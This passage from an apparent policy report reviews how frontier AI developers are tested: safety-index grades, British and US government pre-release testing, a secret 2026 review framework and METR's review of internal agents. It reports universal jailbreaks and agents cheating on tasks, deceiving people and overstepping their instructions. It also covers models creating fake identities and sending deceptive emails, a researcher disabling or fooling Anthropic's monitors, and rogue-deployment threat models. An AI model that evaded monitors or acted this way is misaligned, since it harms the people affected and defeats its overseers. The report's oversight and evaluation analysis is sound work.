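| Google, including Google DeepMind | 77% | 67% | 50% | C | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 50% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | F | D- | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | – | D- | F | D- |
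| Alibaba | – | – | – | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | F | F | F |

Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, appears in neither.

Three of the index's six risk assessment indicators cover outside testing, which gets no separate grade. The evidence the institute collected for those indicators is more informative than the letter grades.

One of the three records whether a developer has hired outside experts to check its own tests for dangerous capabilities, including the underlying data and its interpretation of the results. The entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine developers.

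Another covers pre-deployment testing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named five outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the British and American government testers. Google DeepMind named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies told the institute that the most time any evaluator had was between two and three weeks, and that they had the final say over what went into their system cards. OpenAI added that outsiders finished testing only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. Anthropic named only UK AISI for Claude Opus 4.7. Meta named eight organisations for its Muse Spark model but did not say how it paid them or whether they could publish. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing, and the institute found no sign of any at xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

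The third indicator covers bug bounties. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for finding one in GPT-5.5. Both companies make participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public may not learn about the flaws they find. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects notice. xAI's programme excludes problems with the model's behaviour.

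Parts of the institute's summary don't match this evidence. The summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, but the evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before it deployed its model widely inside the company. The summary also describes Meta's bounties as covering catastrophic risks, while the sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security. The experts graded from the sheets, so these slips may not have affected the letter grades, but it's worth checking the summary against the sheets before relying on it.

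### Silence, paperwork and judgement

Both trackers treat silence much like failure. A developer that says nothing may have done no outside testing, may have done some without describing it, or may have agreed to keep it private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and gave certain government tests as an example.

A blank entry is stronger evidence that a company did nothing if the company would have had a reason to publicise the work. An outside audit of a developer's safety tests would be good publicity, so nine blanks are fairly strong evidence that nobody commissioned one. A blank for the protection of model weights is weaker evidence, because describing the defences could help a thief, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised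 to publish proof that they were keeping their promises.

This way of scoring rewards companies for publishing documents, so a developer can raise its score by writing a web page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish, but they consider this fairer than relying on leaks. The index has a similar problem. One of its reviewers judged that xAI's safety framework leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding", since nobody has clear authority to act on them. xAI still received a D for frameworks, slightly above the D- that Alibaba and Z.ai received with no framework.

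Companies gain little by admitting that they lack outside testing. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none and received an F for risk assessment, the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not answer the survey. The index gives some credit for answering the survey, but in a different domain.

The graders' judgement affects the scores in both projects. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. The paper calls this agreement substantial, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. The researchers published a reason for every final score, so readers can dispute individual decisions.

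The index gives readers less information about its scoring. Its reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If a developer's internal testing deserves a B (3.0) and its outside testing an F (0), a reviewer who weighs the two equally would give it 1.5, a D+, while one who gives internal testing four-fifths of the weight would give it 2.4, a C+.

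Small differences between grades therefore mean very little. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, which the results table reports as a C and the accompanying text as a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the table appears to round down. In a domain graded by all seven reviewers, if one had raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, enough for a C+. The gap between Anthropic at 2.66 and xAI at 0.65 is far too large to result from a change like that.

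The overall grade reflects the institute's own views as well as whether developers keep their promises. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. No developer had promised the White House or the Seoul summit that it would sign. This is only one of ten indicators in its domain, and companies that reject the institute's politics can still score well on the others.

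Nobody at either project can confirm that what the companies publish is true. The Future of Life Institute calls this a significant limitation and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A developer that overstated its evaluators' findings would probably get a higher grade if the evaluators were bound to secrecy.

### How the developers have replied

The companies' fullest replies are their survey answers. Five of the eight companies covered in the index's December 2025 edition answered the survey. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this "a win for transparency". But the panel found the companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

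Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered again in 2026. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Its failure to respond does not fully explain the lower grade. The reviewers also found large gaps in xAI's own safety tests, and the new edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to a domain that xAI failed.

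Several companies have also published their own accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagree with parts of them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by releasing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave credit only for information beyond what is already public. The White House text does not state that condition, so Meta has a reasonable argument, but it still received the point for sharing information with other companies through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

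Salesforce's case is weaker. It cited its bug bounty as proof that it invites outsiders to find flaws, but never said that the bounty covers its AI systems.

The researchers thought Anthropic did better on this point by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken. They recommend that future pledges require something similar from every signatory, such as a report six months after signing. These reports would make it much easier to tell a broken promise from an undocumented one, but companies would still be reporting on themselves, and the researchers also want the disclosures to be verifiable.

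### Where the trackers agree and disagree

The four developers that appear in both projects rank in nearly the same order. Google comes third and Meta fourth in both. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on the White House commitments by only one indicator out of 30, and the index reverses the two.

The trackers read many of the same documents, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, another nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of developers. A developer that writes thorough system cards will probably do well with all the trackers.

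Shared documents are less of a problem for tracking changes to published promises, because anyone can compare an old version with a new one. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. The scores for the White House commitments rely on evidence from 2024, so they could not reflect these retreats. They also describe OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies have long since replaced.

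The trackers disagree most about how good the leaders are. OpenAI's 83% suggests a much stronger performance than a C does, mostly because the trackers used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. The index's reviewers compared developers with what they thought adequate for very dangerous technology, and no company earned more than a C+.

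Outside testing shows the same split. Anthropic received full marks for red-teaming in the White House scores, but one of the index's reviewers wrote that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Both can be right, because outside biologists and hackers had attacked Anthropic's models, but there was no public record of anyone independent checking the company's own tests and the conclusions it drew from them. Neither score shows whether an evaluator could have published a bad result. The institute's evidence sheets partly address this. They record that OpenAI's evaluators need its approval to publish what they find before release, and that Anthropic may review and redact what its evaluators write.

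## Government testing before release in Britain and the United States

The British and American government testers named in developers' system cards have no legal right to see a model before release. Britain began publicly seeking that access at a summit in November 2023, and developers have granted it by agreement. In 2026 the US government also gave developers reason to worry about refusing.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

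On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. The UK government's record of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several others as participants. They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations happen.

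No company committed to handing over a model. The statement doesn't specify when testers should get access, for how long, or to which version of a model. A UK government press release described the outcome as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. This fairly describes what the governments said about their own role, but the companies had agreed to very little.

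Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, UK AISI) at the summit and wanted it ready to assess the models due in 2024. That spring, Politico reported that most of the companies had not cooperated. According to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only London-based Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

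Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clark had a point, since the British institute was a few months old and nobody had worked out how a government should test a commercial model shortly before launch. Clegg's explanation is harder to credit, because the American institute's first testing agreements, signed that August, did not include Meta.

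The three companies had not done what Sunak announced, but they had not breached the written statement, which did not require them to share models.

Anthropic soon overcame the difficulty Clark described, giving the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. But developers were still not required to share models for evaluation, as Hersey pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (September 2025). By then, campaigners were also disputing whether Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in time.

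### The first joint tests

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The institute would receive "major new models" before and after public release and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not define "major" or set a minimum period of access.

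The two institutes first tested an American model together that autumn, when Anthropic gave them an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1 for the same abilities, but not its safeguards. Both reports included a warning that the testers' time and resources were limited, but neither gave the number of days they had.

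In the published results, Claude solved 32.5% of the American testers' 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best earlier model at 35%, while o1 solved 45%. The British testers used a different set of challenges, some of them private. At the level they called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best model they compared it with. o1 therefore looked like a clear advance in hacking only in the American tests, which is a good reason to have more than one tester. The American testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts.

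Both companies received the findings before release, so the tests could influence their decisions to release the models. Outsiders could judge those decisions only afterwards, because the Claude report came out on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released that one.

Later news of the American tests came largely from the developers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the government's testers had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. This suggests the testing was useful, but a developer has less reason to publicise a flaw it cannot fix.

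### More developers sign with the American centre

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among these companies. Around then, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that no new law was needed for developers to give CAISI a few weeks' access to any model with materially new capabilities.

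The new agreements provide for joint research and pre-release testing. CAISI said developers often supply models for testing with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But a signed agreement does not show how much testing follows, and a month after xAI signed, the Future of Life Institute had still found no sign of outside testing at the company.

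CAISI's best-known public reports concern Chinese open-weight models. It may not publish many more. According to unnamed sources cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

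They had to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. These partners are meant to include organisations that can use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure.

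Under the order, the government's access lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe the window as up to 30 days before release. If those partners then have the model for two weeks, the government could first see it six weeks before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would also comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* records that industry representatives objected to the longer period because it would slow their releases.

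The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway without a new or existing statute to authorise it, and the order cited none. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used a different kind of power under an existing statute.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

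On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ordering it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explained in an essay summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

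The shutdown does not seem to have come from the government's own testing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes it to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak and criticises the lack of any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic had given American government testers early access since 2024, but it still lost a product after launch.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defends close government scrutiny, arguing that the country cannot compromise safety for companies' profits or let adversaries have hacking tools that may soon be the world's best. It also reports that Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide the models to specific trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. For the first decision, the department cited "progress" on safeguards and on the risk that the models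 would reach the wrong hands.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the federal government had vetted the partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

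The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank firmly opposes Trump but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its conclusion is plausible because the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, though nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

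American officials can therefore probably get early access to almost any important closed model they ask for. In practice, their access is much more secure than the British institute's, but it depends on the threat of export controls, which the government can use or withhold without explaining its standard. In June the government was not applying the framework at all, because officials had not finished writing it.

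### A framework that only participants may read

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and that the companies agreed to the framework. The administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

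Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to people who briefed reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It leaves out open models, which is a large gap in a scheme for testing before release because nobody can recall an open model once its weights are public. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

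During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own employees. If that is right, the framework would restrict the internal use of unreleased models, which most earlier proposals neglected. But officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, so testers would probably not see the earlier checkpoints that Apollo Research considers necessary.

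Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, objected to what he called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House to publish the text.

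The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records in August and sued four federal offices on 1 September, seeking the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

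In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail the index of withheld records sent with the letter.

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The grounds for withholding it include national security.
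- The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May.
- The other 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists.

The emails listed in the index begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were apparently choosing which customers could have unreleased models before the rules for doing so were finished. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

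### What a private test tells the public

When a government tests a model and publishes nothing, the public may learn from a system card that the test took place. Like the redacted report in the Larkfield example, a mention of the test is barely evidence of the results, because it could appear regardless of what the testers found.

A government that can stop a release changes this a little. Suppose officials would block nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones. If someone thought a model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe, they could lower their estimate of the chance that it was dangerous from 50% to 10% after officials allowed its release. But the calculation requires both error rates, and the public knows neither.

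The public therefore can't infer much from the approval of GPT-5.6. It shows that the administration was willing to allow a broad launch after 12 days, but not which tests the model passed, whether OpenAI changed anything, or whether officials looked at any danger besides hacking. The suspension of Anthropic's models is just as hard to interpret, because the administration was fighting the company in court at the time over a separate dispute with the Defense Department. Commerce cited progress on safeguards when it relented, but outsiders cannot check what had improved.

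### The security case for secrecy

Private testing can still make people safer. If testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, users benefit even if they never hear about it. Trusted partners can also use a powerful hacking model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get a similar tool.

There are good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and the scores would mean little. A detailed report on what a model can attack would help attackers. Testers with security clearances can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. Developers are also more willing to hand over an unreleased model if its details will not reach competitors. In its letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

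These reasons justify withholding the test questions, the technical findings and perhaps the partners' names. They are much less convincing as reasons to withhold the framework's definitions, the length of a review, the legal authority behind it, or a company's right to challenge a decision. The executive order required a classified benchmarking process but not a secret framework. The government still maintained that it could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

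A column in Semafor compares the framework with drug approval and car safety, where nobody would accept secret tests. The columnist suspects the government has less to hide than critics fear, because its methods for evaluating models are still immature. That may well be true, and it would weaken the case for secrecy, because immature methods give the public more reason to want outside experts to examine them.

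Britain's institute has shown that a government can publish findings without revealing its tests. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the findings embarrassed it as well as the developers. It published them anyway and said it was building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

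The American framework could limit which models the British institute can test and report on. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in *Lawfare*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the American models it most needs to test. CAISI would keep its access but is reportedly under orders not to publish.

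## METR's 2026 review inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, while CAISI was signing testing agreements with more developers, METR was finishing a review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all agreed to the same exercise. The review covered the AI agents that the companies use for their own engineering and research, including any models that might never be released to the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which helped METR negotiate the agreements, says the report is more than 300 pages long.

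METR had been working towards this review for over a year. In its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it argued that developers should disclose how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. METR's *Progress Report*, from November 2025, contains the plan to assess each company as a whole, repeat the assessment periodically, and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

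### What the companies supplied

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning text. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used AI, how it monitored its agents and how quickly its models were improving.

METR then wrote a private report for each participant. The companies decided what METR could disclose of their non-public information, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. They could comment on it but could not block publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions.

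Readers don't know exactly which models METR tested. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that METR does not say whether it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also had no obvious way to confirm that a company had provided its best model. Testing a model through an interface can show how good it is, but not whether the company has a better one. But a company that provided a much weaker model would have risked being caught, because METR could compare that model with public ones and with the company's own account of its progress.

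### How METR checked the answers

METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try to do harm) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the main evidence for each part. The table separates what METR tested from what the companies told it.

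| Part of the question | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's; eight open-ended tasks | How they used agents internally |
| Motive | Cheating during METR's tasks and evaluations | Incidents they reported, in public or privately; how they trained and red-teamed their models |
| Opportunity | Four benchmarks without written reasoning; experiments on misleading reasoning; three weeks of tests inside Anthropic | Model architecture; how they trained reasoning; how they monitored agents |

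METR could check claims about means most thoroughly, because it had access to the models. For claims about opportunity, it had to rely much more on the companies' word. For example, METR concluded that monitors that read a model's reasoning would probably work, because the most advanced models needed written reasoning to do hard tasks. It tested this by making models answer without reasoning. But the conclusion also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could make the reasoning read well without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so a monitor could miss a problem. The statements did not rule out that training had this effect by accident.

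Only Anthropic let METR test its monitoring from the inside. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks there with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving model. An Anthropic employee had initiated this project separately from the review, and METR included the findings. Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR believes monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. A current model would have to do that planning in text that monitors can read, so the same attacks would be much harder for it.

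80,000 Hours reports that Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is reassuring, but 32 examples is a small set. A model that could pick correctly 60% of the time would get about 19 right on average, but it could easily get only 16 or 17, which would look like guessing.

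METR had no comparable test for Google, Meta or OpenAI, so it knew about their monitoring mainly from the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic may look worse in the report only because it allowed closer scrutiny. Wiblin warns listeners not to conclude that Anthropic is uniquely vulnerable.

### Differences between the companies' answers

The companies' answers about their use of AI are difficult to compare. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, quotes three of the answers. Anthropic reported that AI writes "a large percentage" of its code, Google that AI assists with "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI that AI assistance is "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows". None of these phrases contains a number, so Anthropic's "large percentage" could be 40% or 95%. The assistance Google describes could be anything from suggested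 lines of code to agents that write whole programs.

The companies also controlled access to model weights differently. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not have introduced it by May, and Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta. The newsletter also reports that METR did not know of any of the four companies strictly requiring human oversight of agents' actions.

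METR did not rank the companies and tried to avoid obvious comparisons between them. This probably helped persuade four competitors to join the same review, since none risked being ranked last. The report is therefore much better evidence about the industry than about any one company. Its main conclusion would be little help to a customer who wanted to know whether Google controls its agents better than Meta does.

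### What METR concluded

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going once a company made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents did only some of the necessary work well. METR found that they could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in four attempts.

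The evidence on motive is mostly about cheating. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions, deceived people or both. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that agents cheated in 16% of their successful runs on the hardest tasks. The 44 incidents don't show how often agents misbehave, because they were drawn from METR's tests, public documents and private reports by the companies. A company that monitored its agents closely and reported frankly would have contributed more incidents.

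Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The agents misbehaved to finish hard tasks or to appear to have finished them. The introduction to Wiblin's episode goes further, dropping METR's "plausibly" and describing models that could start rogue deployments in pursuit of "their own independent goals". Wiblin's explanation in the episode itself is closer to the evidence. He says an agent that runs out of computing power halfway through a task has a reason to take more.

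The conclusion applies only to those four weeks. METR published it nine weeks after they ended, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. The report was therefore probably already too reassuring about the newest models when it was published.

### Redactions and the right to leave

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, a much broader right than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow.

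METR stated at the top of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Larkfield's second contract ruled out this kind of statement.

METR decided which cuts mattered, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. The companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts. This matters little to readers who only want METR's overall conclusion, but someone who wants to know, for example, how often a particular company's staff read their monitoring alerts can't tell whether the draft included that information.

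Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the review for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. Four companies still stayed and accepted a report that their agents could plausibly go rogue on a small scale. The finding may have been easier to accept because it covered all of them. If METR had found a serious problem at only one company, that company would have had a much stronger reason to leave.

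METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and challenged redactions only when it had relatively strong grounds. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out claims that are hard to defend is ordinary good practice, but it would bias the report if METR did not hold flattering claims to the same standard.

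Money is less of a problem. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers do give it free access to their models. According to its *Updates*, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It could withstand the loss of any one company's goodwill financially, but it would then have nothing to review at that company.

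METR accepts that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. The advocacy newsletter calls on Congress to require such reviews and attributes the pilot's weaknesses to voluntary cooperation rather than METR's design. Voluntary cooperation is only part of the explanation, because METR chose how hard to resist redactions.

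### Who was missing

METR does not say in its executive summary or progress report whether it invited xAI or any Chinese developer to take part. A company missing from the review may not have been invited, may have declined, or may have joined and then left, since participants could withdraw without public notice.

METR has had some contact with xAI, which it lists among the companies that provided access and free use of models. METR has also evaluated models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, but without the companies' involvement. Such tests provide no information about how a developer uses or monitors its agents.

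METR's home page also lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but Amazon did not take part in the 2026 review.

### A company-wide review and a launch test compared

METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its launch in June 2026, three weeks after publishing the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) used the model through an interface and received little information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that they could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate weeks-long research projects fully and reliably, but it based this judgment partly on trends described in the report.

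The launch test could inform a decision about one product, but it could not show what permissions Anthropic's agents had or whether anyone was watching them. A model that a company never launches would not get a launch test. METR therefore considers periodic reviews of whole companies much more promising for assessing the risks of misaligned agents. It also says the pilot's wider access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

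Periodic reviews also leave a gap. 80,000 Hours describes METR's method as suitable for use every six months. A developer could finish training a model a week after one review ends and use it throughout the company for most of the time before the next. Launch tests would catch some of these models, so the two methods work better together.

### After the pilot

In May, METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It has since listed another risk assessment exercise, covering August to October. But the assessments in METR's *Updates* between the pilot and 5 November each deal with a single company. In one, published in October, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. This was the second time METR had examined a company's monitors from the inside, seven months after the first.

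The terms of the later work varied. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened with a statement that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, which was much less reassuring than the pilot's redaction statement.

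## OpenAI: early testing partners, then assessors with limited access

METR began working with OpenAI three years before the 2026 pilot. In March 2023, when METR was still a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, it published an evaluation of GPT-4. METR lists at least eight more evaluations of OpenAI models done in partnership with the company since then, up to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and had let outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, those teams examined long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, the planning of laboratory work, and hacking.

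METR's results sometimes came well after a model's release. Its entry for GPT-4o dates from August 2024, nearly three months after launch, and its entry for o1 came eight weeks after release. Each of its five entries from GPT-4.5 onwards has the same date as the model's release or preview.

Most of the complaints were about time. In 2024, news reports said that OpenAI had rushed its own safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. In April 2025, METR said it was given little time to test o3 and o4-mini compared with o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had seen o3 manipulate tests in its own favour, and it expected the models to score higher with more work on drawing out their abilities. Short tests therefore tend to make a developer's model look safer, because an evaluator who runs out of time before finding the best way to prompt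 it will report lower scores for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. This is consistent with METR's account, since an evaluator can receive two versions of a model and still have too few days to study either.

Testing periods were still short in 2026. Before GPT-6 Astra was released in September, Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It looked for deception and sabotage in six test environments and found low rates of misbehaviour, but did not consider this substantial evidence either way. Three days may be enough to detect frequent misbehaviour, but not to work out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

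### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

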